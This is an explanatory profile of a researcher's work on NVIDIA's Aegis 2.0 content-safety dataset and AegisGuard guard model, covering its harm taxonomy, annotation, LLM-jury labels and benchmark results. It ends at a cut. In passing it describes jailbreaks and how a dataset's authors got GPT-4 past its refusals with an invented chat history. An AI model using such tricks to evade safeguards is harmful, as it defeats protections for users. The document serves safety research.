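# Aishwarya Padmakumar's work on content-safety datasets and guard models at NVIDIA

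## From dialogue research to content safety at NVIDIA

Aishwarya Padmakumar is a language-technology researcher who worked for most of a decade on dialogue systems, many of them for robots, and then on content safety at NVIDIA. Most of her publicly visible safety work is in one paper, *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025). It presents a dataset of 34,248 samples labeled for harm, each either a prompt to a chatbot or a prompt with its reply. Developers can use the dataset to train guard models, which are separate models that label a user's message or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe.

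The paper lists an NVIDIA email address for Padmakumar, who was therefore certainly employed there as of January 2025, though the job title and joining date are uncertain. On a personal site last updated in November 2020, Padmakumar (2020) gave the current job as Applied Scientist at Alexa AI, Amazon's conversational software group, and the CV there ends at the same point. The dblp bibliography page *Aishwarya Padmakumar* lists a paper on Amazon's Alexa robot challenge from August 2023. This suggests a move in late 2023 or in 2024, though papers often appear after an author has left.

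Padmakumar's current position is also unconfirmed. NVIDIA's report on one of its large language models, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), lists Padmakumar alphabetically among several hundred contributors, without giving a role. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) lists four other Aegis 2.0 authors but not Padmakumar. This is weak evidence that Padmakumar has left NVIDIA, because people also drop off such lists when they change projects.

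Aegis 2.0 has seven authors, listed in this order: Shaona Ghosh, Prasoon Varshney, Makesh Narsimhan Sreedhar, Padmakumar, Traian Rebedea, Jibin Rajan Varghese and Christopher Parisien. A footnote marks Ghosh, Varshney and Sreedhar as "Primary and equal contributors" and does not distinguish among the other four. NVIDIA names Varshney and Ghosh as contacts on the model card (the public description page) of the guard model it later released. Padmakumar probably had a supporting role, and the paper's opinions are shared by all seven authors.

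### Robots that learn by asking

Padmakumar did a doctorate under Raymond Mooney at the University of Texas at Austin from 2015 to 2020, with a thesis titled *Dialog as a Vehicle for Lifelong Learning of Grounded Language Understanding Systems*. A "grounded" system ties words to things it can perceive, such as "yellow" to something in a camera image. Lifelong learning is useful because people will use words that a robot wasn't taught in the laboratory, and the robot can learn them through conversation.

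In an early paper, *Integrated Learning of Dialog Strategies and Semantic Parsing* (2017), Padmakumar, Thomason and Mooney trained two components of such a robot together, from conversation alone. The semantic parser turns a sentence into a formal command, and the dialogue strategy decides what the robot should say or ask next. Researchers had usually trained them separately. Joint training worked better than training either component by itself on a simulated task of instructing a robot.

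The idea most particular to this period is opportunistic active learning. In ordinary active learning, a system chooses which examples a person should label to improve it most, often from a large pool of data. A robot in the middle of a job can ask only about the objects around it, and its user is waiting. Opportunistic active learning fits the questions into that conversation anyway. Suppose a user asks for the yellow mug, and the robot's model of the word "metal" is poor. The robot can ask whether the kettle on the same table is metal. The question takes the user a few seconds and doesn't help the robot find the mug, but the answer improves the robot for the next person who wants something metal.

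Earlier work had shown that such questions improve a robot's understanding of descriptions when it has to pick out an object. The remaining problem was when to ask them, since too many would annoy the current user and too few would not improve the robot's understanding. In *Learning a Policy for Opportunistic Active Learning*, Padmakumar, Stone and Mooney (2018) used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a reward, to make this decision. They found that the program could learn a policy, a rule for choosing the next move, that balanced finishing the present task against improving the model for later ones. A later paper by Padmakumar and Mooney extended the choice to clarification questions, which do serve the present request.

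### Household tasks in a simulator

At Amazon, Padmakumar worked on open-domain dialogue and on dialogue that combines language with images. The main dataset from those years is TEACh (Task-Driven Embodied Agents That Chat), which Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues (2022) built from conversations between pairs of people. In each pair, one person knew the household task, and the other controlled a robot in a simulated home and had to find out the task by talking. The pairs produced over 3,000 conversations, with 39,500 utterances in total.

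TEACh came with three benchmarks. In Execution from Dialog History, a model receives the conversation so far and predicts the low-level actions the robot should take next. In the second, a model predicts the whole series of actions from a finished conversation, and in the third, models play both parts. In *Dialog Acts for Task Driven Embodied Agents*, Gella, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) labelled every utterance in TEACh with its purpose, such as giving an instruction or asking a question. Models that used these labels scored up to 2 points higher on Execution from Dialog History, a small gain for so much labelling.

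*Multimodal Embodied Plan Prediction Augmented with Synthetic Embodied Dialogue* (Padmakumar, Inan and colleagues, 2023) tested models on an easier version of such tasks, asking them for a plan, a coarser list of steps, instead of individual movements. Models that took in both images and text did better than text-only models but still fell far short of the correct plans. Because human conversations are slow and expensive to collect, the team also generated artificial ones. Image-and-text models trained on the artificial conversations outperformed text-only models trained on the human ones. That comparison changes both the type of input and the training data, so it leaves open whether artificial conversations are as good as human ones.

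Two other Amazon papers have some bearing on Padmakumar's later work. In *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets*, Kim, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) reported that their best model set a record on the validation data of ALFRED, a popular benchmark for robot instructions, but underperformed on the test data. They suspected that the same thing happens unnoticed in much of machine learning. Jin, Mehri and colleagues (2023), including Padmakumar, studied how to align language models, or train them to behave as people want, using feedback that people write in ordinary language.

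The CSAuthors bibliography page *Aishwarya Padmakumar* lists 23 papers from 2015 to 2025. Judging by the titles, only Aegis 2.0 is about content safety. One can infer a connection to the earlier work, since TEACh and Aegis 2.0 are both collections of labelled conversations, and in both settings the researchers added machine-written text where human material ran short. Padmakumar's own site and CV can't confirm this connection because they predate the safety work by about four years.

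### What a guard model does

A developer can call a guard model at two points in a conversation. When a user sends a message, the software around the chatbot first passes it to the guard model with a list of the kinds of content that count as unsafe. The guard model returns a label and, if the label is "unsafe", usually the categories that apply. The surrounding software, not the guard model, then decides whether to forward the message to the chatbot or turn the user away, and it can use the categories to tell the user why.

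If the message goes through, the chatbot writes a reply, and the guard model can check that too before the user sees it. To judge the reply, the guard model needs the user's message for context. "Mix them in equal parts", for example, is safe advice about oil and vinegar but dangerous advice about certain cleaning products. In an example on NVIDIA's model card, a user wants to work out a woman's address from a photograph of her house. The chatbot suggests street-level imagery and a property site, and the guard model labels both the message and the reply unsafe, in the privacy category.

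The two labels can also differ. If the chatbot had declined to help find the house, the message would still be unsafe but the reply would be safe. A guard model that copied the message's label onto the reply would flag every such refusal.

### Precision, recall and F1

Guard models make mistakes in both directions, and researchers usually report them with a score called F1. It combines two simpler measures. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard model flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

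F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In an example set of 1,000 messages, 100 are harmful. A strict guard model flags 120 messages, 80 of which are harmful. Its precision is 80 ÷ 120, or 0.67, and its recall is 80 ÷ 100, or 0.80, which gives an F1 of 0.73. The table compares this model with a lenient one and with one that flags everything.

| Guard model | Messages flagged | Harmful messages among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
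|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 120 | 80 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Lenient | 76 | 64 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Flags everything | 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a guard model cannot score well by flagging everything or by flagging nothing. With plain accuracy, a guard model that flagged nothing would still score 90%, because it would classify 900 of these 1,000 messages correctly while missing every harmful one.

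F1 also doesn't show how a model's errors divide between missed harm and false alarms. The strict and lenient guard models have the same score, but the strict one misses 20 harmful messages and raises 40 false alarms, while the lenient one misses 36 and raises 12. The strict model would suit a service for teenagers better, and the lenient one would suit a tool for crime novelists. When a paper reports "harmfulness F1", harmful content is the class the guard model is meant to detect, as in this example, and the score runs from 0 to 1.

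### The case for a separate screen

Ghosh and colleagues begin by contrasting two ways of making a chatbot safe. A developer can train the chatbot to be safe. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does this by rewarding replies that people prefer, while Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, has a model criticise and revise its own replies against written principles. Or the developer can screen users' messages and the chatbot's replies without changing the chatbot's training.

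They object to relying on training partly because both methods take a lot of resources. They say both also require harmful content to be classified in advance. The resulting chatbots remain vulnerable to attack, and nobody has settled how to make a chatbot safe without making it less helpful.

Some of this applies to screening as well. A guard model needs a list of harms, just as safety training does. It may have the advantage that the list can change later, since a developer who can supply a new list along with the message does not have to retrain the chatbot. Experiments are needed to show whether guard models reliably follow an unfamiliar list. NVIDIA also warns on the model card that its guard model is itself a language model, and that a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around safety measures, can lead it to label unsafe content as safe. An attacker would still have to get past both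 the guard model and a well-trained chatbot, so the argument supports adding a guard model more than it supports doing without safety training.

The authors also criticize existing screening tools. OpenAI's moderation system and Google's Perspective API sort text into categories fixed by their owners. Because these systems are closed, outsiders cannot adapt them to emerging risks, and the authors give self-harm and illegal activities as examples. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are more flexible because they are built on large language models, whose general knowledge helps with categories that were not in their training. But Meta and Google did not release the training data, so other researchers cannot correct or extend it. The authors add that ShieldGemma covers only four categories and handles one policy at a time, so checking a message for several kinds of harm takes several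 passes.

This complaint is about who gets to improve the tools, and someone could accept it while thinking the closed tools work well. The complaint also serves NVIDIA's interests, since the company offers businesses a guard model of its own. Still, companies faced a real gap. Public datasets for training guard models existed, but the authors point out that several contained text from OpenAI's models, or from models trained on such text, which restricts commercial use. GPT-4 had generated 85% of the training portion of WildGuardMix, a large public dataset of this kind. A company that wanted to train its own guard model for a product needed data with human labels, named categories of harm and no such restriction.

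## How the Aegis 2.0 dataset and its risk categories were made

### The licensing problem

Ghosh and colleagues present Aegis 2.0 as the first dataset for training guard models that is fully suitable for commercial use. They compare it with six earlier datasets. Three of these contain only test data, so the claim depends on the other three. The table shows the authors' ratings of those three. Adversarial prompts are jailbreaks and similar attacks.

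| Dataset | Adversarial prompts | Human-labelled training data | Human-labelled risk categories | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | No | Yes | No | No |
| WildGuardMix | Yes | No | No | No |
| BeaverTails | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Aegis 2.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Text from OpenAI's models is the obstacle in all three cases. The replies in ToxicChat come from Vicuna, which was trained on shared ChatGPT conversations, and those in BeaverTails come from Alpaca, which was trained on other text by OpenAI's models. For WildGuardMix, the counts in *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) roughly support the 85% figure for GPT-4's share, since about 87% of the training items are synthetic. GPT-4 wrote many of the prompts and checked the labels, but a mix of other models wrote most of the replies.

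The comparison omits NVIDIA's first Aegis dataset. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) described about 26,000 human-labelled samples in *AEGIS*, with named risk categories and replies from a Mistral model. That dataset would probably have matched Aegis 2.0 in every column except adversarial prompts and perhaps commercial use, which its licence may not allow. If the licence does allow it, Aegis 2.0 is a first only because it adds adversarial prompts.

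Aegis 2.0 may also contain text generated by an OpenAI model, in at most about 3% of its samples. One of its four sources of prompts is *Do-Not-Answer*, 939 risky questions that Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) generated with GPT-4. GPT-4 tended to refuse this task, so they gave it an invented chat history in which it had already begun to help. Ghosh and colleagues say that a legal department verified the licences of all their source datasets. Mindgard, an AI-testing company, lists Do-Not-Answer in its *AI Safety Datasets* under a permissive licence, Apache 2.0. But the people who compiled the questions granted that licence, and it may not settle whether OpenAI's restrictions still apply to the text. Ghosh and colleagues raise the same objection to WildGuardMix.

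### The categories of harm

The taxonomy, or list of harm categories, has 12 core categories and 9 finer ones. Three further labels cover everything else.

| Group | Labels |
|---|---|
| Core categories | Hate/Identity Hate; Sexual; Sexual (minor); Violence; Suicide and Self Harm; Threat; Harassment; Profanity; Guns/Illegal Weapons; Controlled/Regulated Substances; Criminal Planning/Confessions; PII/Privacy (personal information) |
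| Finer categories | Illegal Activity; Immoral/Unethical; Unauthorized Advice; Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy; Fraud/Deception; Copyright/Trademark/Plagiarism; High Risk Government Decision Making; Malware; Manipulation |
| Further labels | Safe; Needs Caution; Other |

The team began with categories that overlap with those of OpenAI's moderation system, Perspective API, Llama Guard and a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, which makes it easier to test a guard model on other people's data. The team then split some broad categories so that NVIDIA's customers could screen for narrower ones. It separated sexual content about minors from other sexual content, and harassment from hate. It grouped confessions with criminal planning because people may tell a chatbot about their crimes, and noticing a confession might help prevent a more serious crime.

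Each core category has a written policy. The policy for Criminal Planning/Confessions, for example, allows a chatbot to help people understand how criminals operate, but not in enough detail to serve as a plan. A sample can belong to several categories, and annotators were instructed to choose the smallest set that fits.

Annotators chose Other when content was unsafe but none of the 12 core categories applied. They then picked from a list of candidate categories or described the hazard in their own words, with an explanation. The researchers later merged these notes into the nine finer categories. If one annotator had written "fake charity" and another "romance scam", both notes could have gone under Fraud/Deception. This method lets a team find hazards it didn't anticipate, but only if they occur in the prompts it collected.

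The notes came from few samples. In 2024, Ghosh and colleagues counted 132 under Other, out of about 26,000, and called the nine resulting categories sparse. A guard model therefore has few examples of each category to learn from, but naming the categories in its instructions raised its average score slightly.

Most of this taxonomy predates Padmakumar's documented involvement. The 2024 paper, which doesn't list Padmakumar as an author, already had the same 12 core categories, plus Other, Needs Caution and nine finer categories. Aegis 2.0 replaced Economic Harm with Manipulation, and changed the category for political campaigning and misinformation to one for politics, misinformation and conspiracy theories. The Aegis 2.0 paper describes the taxonomy as expanded to include more hazards, but the number of categories did not change.

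### Needs Caution

Some content is neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe. The annotation instructions give the example of a line accusing someone of wanting to hurt the speaker, which either a frightened person or someone joking might write. Annotators could label such content Needs Caution instead of guessing, leaving the decision to the developer.

Ghosh and colleagues contrast a chat assistant for gaming with a product for business users. Gamers are likely to tolerate dark humour and dramatic dialogue, so the gaming company can count Needs Caution samples as safe when it trains its guard model. The company serving business users can use the same labelled data but count those samples as unsafe.

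People labelled 29,048 of the samples, and by majority vote 10,196 were safe, 15,012 unsafe and 3,840 Needs Caution, the label for ambiguous samples. The unsafe share of this human-labelled data is 52% if a developer counts the ambiguous samples as safe and 65% if they count them as unsafe. The developer has to decide before training, so changing the threshold later could mean retraining the guard model. For the Aegis 2.0 paper, the team trained only the permissive version, which counts ambiguous samples as safe, and left the stricter one for future work. The 2024 paper had tested both.

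One weakness is that the label's definition covers both text that is mildly toxic or breaks social norms and text that nobody can judge without more context. A gaming company might want to allow a crude joke but block a message that could be a real threat, and it can't do that if both have the same label.

### Prompts and replies

The team took its prompts from four public datasets. Anthropic's hh-rlhf contains prompts that people wrote, along with their preferences between chatbot replies. Do Anything Now is a collection of jailbreak prompts from real use. The other two are AART and Do-Not-Answer.

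The authors say they took potentially harmful prompts from real-world interactions, unlike teams that rely on synthetic ones, but this is true of only part of the data. Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *AART*, had a Google language model write prompts by combining a type of harm, a format and a place, such as a how-to guide to tax evasion in Chile. Their demonstration set has 3,269 prompts. With the 939 from Do-Not-Answer, Aegis 2.0 could contain up to about 4,200 distinct machine-written prompts. People probably wrote most of the rest, so Aegis 2.0 does differ from synthetic datasets, but less than the authors suggest.

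Aegis 2.0 also has less variety than its size suggests, because many of its prompts are very similar. *ExpGuard* (2026), which builds a guard model for specialized fields, started with the 30,007 training prompts of Aegis 2.0 and a set from hh-rlhf. Removing near-duplicates left 21,734 of the Aegis 2.0 prompts, 28% fewer. Some of the discarded prompts may have matched the hh-rlhf set instead of each other, and others may have appeared twice because the Aegis team paired them with more than one reply.

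The team left about half of the prompts without a reply and generated replies to the rest with Mistral 7B, a small open model whose licence allows commercial use. Mistral 7B also complied with many harmful requests. This was useful because a guard model needs examples of harmful replies in its training data to learn to recognise them, and newer chatbots usually refuse to write such replies. The team did not check whether the replies made sense, since its main aim was a balance of harmless and unsafe ones.

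### The annotators

About 12 annotators, all living in the United States, labelled the samples. Eight had a background in creative writing and four in engineering, and all had volunteered after a warning about the material. The labelling software hid each annotator's answers from the others. At least three people labelled each sample, and project leads checked a portion of the work and sent back corrections.

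The annotators agreed roughly 74% of the time. The Aegis 2.0 paper doesn't explain how this figure was calculated, and it could refer to agreement on the exact category or only on whether a sample was safe. Rao and colleagues measured agreement on their own test set with Fleiss' kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. They got 0.55 for harm in prompts and 0.50 for harm in replies, which they call moderate. The two papers' figures are not comparable, but both suggest that careful people often disagree about what is harmful.

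The 74% may also describe an earlier stage of the project. Ghosh and colleagues report 86,736 annotations for Aegis 2.0, which is fewer than the 87,144 needed for three on each of 29,048 samples. The 2024 paper gives the same total and the same 74% for 26,541 samples, and there the total is large enough for three each. The team probably reused both figures from that paper. If it also reused all of those samples, people labelled only about 2,500 more for the new version.

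### Labels for replies

Annotators gave each conversation a single judgement, because judging the prompt and reply separately would have been too cumbersome. If they judged a conversation safe, the team labelled both the prompt and the reply safe. In an unsafe conversation, the prompt, the reply or both could be unsafe.

If a user asks how to rob a house and the chatbot declines, the annotators label the conversation unsafe because of the request, even though the reply is safe.

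For replies in unsafe conversations, the team therefore used a jury of three language models: Mixtral 8x22B, Mistral NeMo and Gemma 2 27B. Each model labelled the reply safe or unsafe and listed the categories of harm if it chose unsafe. The team used the majority label and kept every category that any of the models had listed. In the burglary example, two votes for "safe" would be enough to correct the reply's label. The table shows how the process works for three conversations.

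| Conversation | Annotators' label | Prompt label | Reply label |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for a recipe, chatbot gives one | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| User asks how to rob a house, chatbot helps | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe, by jury vote |
| User asks how to rob a house, chatbot declines | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe, by jury vote |

The jury made a large difference to how well the guard model judged replies, but the process does not correct prompt labels. The team labelled every prompt in an unsafe conversation unsafe, reasoning that it was either harmful itself or had led to a harmful reply. An innocent question would be wrongly labelled unsafe if Mistral 7B answered it with an insult.

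The way the jury was chosen also makes Aegis 2.0 less independent of GPT-4 than its licence suggests. The team considered four language models and eight versions of the instructions, and chose the combination whose labels on 2,000 samples best matched those of WildGuard, the guard model that Rao and colleagues trained on WildGuardMix. Licensing restrictions prevented the team from using WildGuard's labels directly. But GPT-4 had helped to write and check WildGuard's training data, so GPT-4's judgements indirectly influenced the choice of jury. WildGuard had probably also been trained on some of the prompts in the comparison, because its training data included some of the hh-rlhf prompts from the first Aegis dataset.

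This influence is limited because the team used WildGuard only to choose among a few options, and the jury did the labelling. A bigger concern is that the team describes the jury's labels as aligned with human judgements but reports checking them only against WildGuard, not directly against people. When Rao and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with those of human annotators, the two agreed on 92% of prompts but only 82% of replies. Replies seem to be harder for a language model to judge, and they are the part of Aegis 2.0 that depends most on language models.

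### Synthetic refusals

Mistral 7B complied so often that the dataset contained few refusals at first. The team added 5,200 refusals by giving harmful prompts to Google's Gemma 2 27B with instructions not to comply. The team asked for several kinds of refusal. Some simply decline, while others offer different help, explain the possible consequences, teach the user something relevant or steer the conversation to a safer subject.

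The team labelled all of these replies safe without human annotation. This is reasonable for plain refusals but riskier for replies that explain or redirect, which could reveal part of what the user wanted. A guard model might also learn to recognise Gemma's style instead of refusals in general. Testing on refusals from other chatbots would help show whether this happens.

### How many samples there are

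The paper's 34,248 samples consist of 16,880 standalone prompts, 12,168 prompts with human-labelled conversations and 5,200 prompts with synthetic refusals. The public release is slightly smaller, with 33,416 samples according to Mindgard. Figures in the guard model's card, NVIDIA's *Model Overview*, explain this total.

| | Training | Validation | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled samples | 25,007 | 1,245 | 1,964 | 28,216 |
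| Synthetic refusals | 5,000 | 200 | 0 | 5,200 |
| Public release | 30,007 | 1,445 | 1,964 | 33,416 |

The number of refusals is the same in both versions, so the 832 missing samples are all human-labelled. NVIDIA doesn't explain the difference. Its model card leaves Do-Not-Answer out of the list of prompt sources, and removing most of that dataset's 939 questions would account for the gap, though this is only a guess. Removing them would also remove most of the GPT-4 text from the prompts.

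Mindgard lists the release under CC-BY-4.0, a licence that allows commercial use if users credit the source. NVIDIA has since renamed the dataset Nemotron Content Safety Dataset V2.

### Limits of the data

Mistral 7B generated all the replies except the refusals. A guard model trained on the dataset may therefore be worse at judging replies from chatbots that write differently, especially newer ones, whose harmful replies may be subtler. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this and say the dataset would benefit from replies by more open models.

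Some of the most serious categories have few samples. The 2024 counts include 66 samples of sexual content about minors, 91 of threats and 190 of suicide and self-harm, compared with 2,979 of criminal planning. The Aegis 2.0 team said in 2025 that it was collecting more data on the first two. It also criticises WildGuardMix for covering child sexual abuse and suicide poorly, which is fair but also applies to Aegis 2.0.

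The data are mainly in English, which *Aegis 2.0* says is likely to weaken guard models in other languages. The paper promised to add more languages, and Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) later adapted the dataset into eight other languages in *CultureGuard*.

The annotators' own views are harder to correct for. The Aegis 2.0 paper notes that the annotators were paid professionals with detailed guidelines, and that they varied in age, ethnicity and religion. It acknowledges that personal and cultural views may still have affected the labels, particularly in ambiguous cases, and that a guard model could become too strict as a result. The quality checks don't fully solve this problem, because when project leads correct annotators, the labels become more consistent but also move closer to the leads' own opinions. A developer in another country would do well to relabel a sample of the data with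 local annotators before relying on it.

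## The first guard model trained on Aegis 2.0 and its test results

To test how useful Aegis 2.0 is as training data, Ghosh and colleagues used it to train a guard model called AegisGuard. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open chat model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how a model behaves.

### What goes in and what comes out

AegisGuard receives one block of text containing an instruction to check for unsafe content, a list of categories, the conversation and the required output format. The standard list has 23 entries: the 12 core categories, the nine finer ones, Other and Needs Caution. In an example on NVIDIA's model card, a user asks for a proposal for a drug trafficking operation in Shanghai. The chatbot hasn't replied yet, so the output has two fields:

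```
{"User Safety": "unsafe",
 "Safety Categories": "Controlled/Regulated Substances, Criminal Planning/Confessions"}
```

If the conversation includes a reply, the output has a third field, "Response Safety". AegisGuard labels the message and the reply in a single pass, whereas NVIDIA says earlier guard models had to check them separately. But the output has only one list of categories for both, so if a message and its reply are unsafe for different reasons, the list doesn't show which reason applies to which.

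The list of unsafe categories includes Needs Caution, but the team counted ambiguous samples as safe in training. The category's inclusion therefore does not mean that AegisGuard will reliably flag ambiguous content.

### Training with LoRA

Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights. The team instead used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, or grids of numbers. For a matrix W, LoRA adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A:

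W′ = W + (α ÷ r) × B × A

The rank, r, is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α scales the addition. AegisGuard uses a rank of 16 and an α of 32. If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million weights, while B and A together contain 131,072, less than 1% as many.

Training took about 15 minutes per epoch (one pass through the data) on eight NVIDIA A100 GPUs. The team tried three and four epochs, so a full run took about an hour at most. With runs this short, a company could easily retrain the guard model to treat ambiguous content as unsafe, or add samples labelled by its own staff.

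### Scores on outside tests

The team tested AegisGuard on three public datasets from other groups. OpenAI's moderation dataset has 1,680 prompts labelled for harms such as hate and violence. WildGuardTest, the test portion of WildGuardMix, has 1,729 items, and the team scored its prompts and replies separately. XSTest mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, and the team used 446 replies to these requests. The table shows harmfulness F1 scores as of early 2025, with averages recalculated from the four scores.

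| Guard model | OpenAI prompts | WildGuardTest prompts | WildGuardTest replies | XSTest replies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.721 | 0.889 | 0.754 | 0.947 | 0.828 |
| AegisGuard with topic-following data | 0.810 | 0.816 | 0.775 | 0.862 | 0.816 |
| AegisGuard | 0.770 | 0.821 | 0.757 | 0.883 | 0.808 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.788 | 0.768 | 0.700 | 0.904 | 0.790 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, untuned | 0.706 | 0.806 | 0.647 | 0.793 | 0.738 |

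Ghosh and colleagues point out that WildGuard had an advantage on WildGuardTest and XSTest because its training data resembled those tests. On OpenAI's dataset, the only one unfamiliar to both models, AegisGuard led by 0.049. AegisGuard also matched WildGuard on WildGuardTest replies with only about a third as many training samples. The paper's claim that the two models perform about equally well seems fair, particularly since AegisGuard's data avoids the licensing problem.

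AegisGuard's lead over Llama Guard 3 8B is smaller than the January 2025 preprint reports. The preprint gives Llama Guard 3 8B an average of 0.764, but the model's four scores average 0.790, which reduces the lead from 0.044 to 0.018. The preprint's averages for three other competitors are also wrong, but one is too high, so the errors don't all favour AegisGuard. They may come from a fifth test that the team dropped from the table, though this is a guess. The April 2025 conference version may have corrected them.

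Llama Guard 3 8B also beat AegisGuard on two of the four tests. The authors call their results "conclusive evidence" that Aegis 2.0 is useful for training, partly because Meta built Llama Guard from the same base model using its own private data. But the untuned base model already beat Llama Guard on WildGuardTest prompts, by 0.806 to 0.768, so little of AegisGuard's lead there comes from Aegis 2.0. The untuned model is a better comparison for judging the dataset. Training it on Aegis 2.0 raised its average score by 0.070, mostly by improving its scores on replies.

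On Aegis 2.0's own test set, AegisGuard scored 0.868 on prompts and 0.866 on replies, compared with 0.819 and 0.835 for WildGuard. This time, AegisGuard was the model trained on similar data. The language models that labelled replies for its training also labelled many of the test replies, so the reply score partly measures how well AegisGuard matches their labels.

### The effect of the jury's labels

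The team also ran ablations, which remove one ingredient at a time to measure its contribution. The LLM jury, three language models that relabelled replies in unsafe conversations, mattered by far the most. Without it, the team gave each reply the annotators' label for the whole conversation, so a polite refusal of a harmful request counted as unsafe. F1 fell to 0.511 on WildGuardTest replies and 0.521 on XSTest.

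The authors compare this to random guessing. The comparison is rough, since random guessing gives an F1 of 0.5 only if half of the replies are harmful, but the model clearly learned little about replies from the labels.

The size of the drop depends on the baseline model. The main results table presents the ablation as a change to a model that averaged 0.803 and was trained without synthetic refusals. The appendix table doesn't specify whether the training data included them. The refusals come with correct labels, so they could have made up for some of the incorrect labels. If the team left them out, the drop overstates how much the finished AegisGuard depends on the jury.

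For comparison, the team trained a version on reply labels from WildGuard. The average rose to 0.824, mainly because the XSTest score reached 0.926. WildGuard's labels probably suit XSTest especially well, but the result also suggests that the jury's labels could be better.

### Finer categories and refusals

The authors argue that a more detailed taxonomy makes a guard model better at telling safe content from unsafe. They trained AegisGuard with three kinds of instructions, keeping the samples and their safe or unsafe labels the same. One listed only the names of the core categories, another described what each core category allows and forbids, and the last listed the names of all 23 labels. The table shows average F1 with and without the synthetic refusals.

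| Categories in the instructions | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Core categories, names only | 0.787 | 0.813 |
| Core categories, with descriptions | 0.793 | 0.812 |
| All 23 labels, names only | 0.803 | 0.808 |

The longer list beats the short one by 0.016 when the training data has no refusals, but the short list is slightly ahead when refusals are included. The main results table includes only the first comparison, and the second is in the appendix. The paper acknowledges that refusals account for some of the longer list's lead, but they account for all of it.

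The Aegis 2.0 paper attributes the benefit of the longer list to WildGuardMix, which contains many risks, such as phishing and malware, that the core categories don't name. That is probably not the main reason, because after the team adds refusals, the longer list gains only 0.002 on WildGuardTest prompts and loses 0.009 on replies. Most of the original benefit came from XSTest, the smallest of the tests, where scores also varied most between training runs. The finer categories may still be useful for telling a user why the software blocked a message, but these results don't show that they help a guard model detect harm.

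Category descriptions made little difference either, and they lengthened each training epoch from 12 minutes to an hour. The authors suspect that Llama's earlier training already covered the meaning of categories such as "Violence", and that the model mainly has to learn the boundary between safe and unsafe content.

### Topic following

A developer may want a chatbot to stay on topic as well as avoid harm. Topic following is the task of judging whether a user's message stays within the subjects the developer allows. Suppose a bank's chatbot has instructions to help customers close an account, and a customer asks about trends in digital payments. The question is harmless but off-topic, so the chatbot should steer the conversation back to closing the account.

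An earlier NVIDIA dataset for topic-following contains 1,080 conversations in nine domains. Ghosh and colleagues mixed it with Aegis 2.0 because topic-following and safety classification both require a model to compare a message with written rules. Because the topic-following rules vary between conversations, while the safety categories in Aegis 2.0 stay much the same, the mixture could teach a guard model to read the rules instead of memorising one set.

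On the outside tests, average F1 rose only from 0.808 to 0.816 with topic-following data. Even this gain may overstate the data's effect, because the team probably also gave that version full category descriptions, which they found closest in style to the topic-following instructions. An AegisGuard trained with descriptions but without topic-following data averaged 0.812.

Another test used four categories that the team had left out of the training instructions. The team wrote a definition for each one and added it when running the model. The medical definition, for example, allows general information about a disease but forbids a personal diagnosis. A language model then generated some prompts that broke the rules and some that followed them.

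| New category | AegisGuard F1 | F1 with topic-following data |
|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 0.722 | 0.748 |
| Legal advice | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Medical advice | 0.895 | 0.941 |
| Explicit image requests | 0.699 | 0.772 |

F1 rose in all four categories, which is encouraging for developers who want to write their own rules. But synthetic prompts may break the rules more obviously than real users do. One of the paper's examples is advice to put all your money into a cryptocurrency because it will make you rich. The categories were also less new than they appear, since the Aegis 2.0 taxonomy already includes Unauthorized Advice and Sexual. If the topic-following version trained on category descriptions, then unlike plain AegisGuard, it had already been trained on text in the format of the new definitions. A fairer test would give both versions the same kind of instructions.

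In further tests on requests to image generators, topic-following data lowered F1 from 0.902 to 0.844 on an internal set of 1,860 prompts but raised it from 0.318 to 0.613 on a public set of prompts that tend to produce nudity. The data may help with some unfamiliar content while making the model worse at content it already handles well.

### How accurate the categories are

Ghosh and colleagues report that AegisGuard identifies the correct category of harm with up to 94% accuracy. A chart of its results on OpenAI's moderation dataset shows 92%, and both figures use a generous definition of a correct answer.

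OpenAI's categories differ from those in Aegis 2.0, so the team listed which AegisGuard answers it would accept for each OpenAI category. For violence, it accepted Violence, Criminal Planning/Confessions or Guns/Illegal Weapons. It also accepted Profanity for sexual content, hate, harassment and graphic violence. The authors reason that these categories overlap, because an insult full of swear words can be both profanity and hate speech. But AegisGuard would also get credit for labelling a hateful message as Profanity even if it contained no swear words.

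The accuracy figures therefore show that AegisGuard usually identifies the broad theme, but they are weaker evidence that it can give a user the specific reason a message was blocked. The team applied a stricter rule to suicide and self-harm and to sexual content involving minors, accepting only the matching category. That is sensible, since a service might want to respond to a message about self-harm with details of a crisis line.

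### The released model

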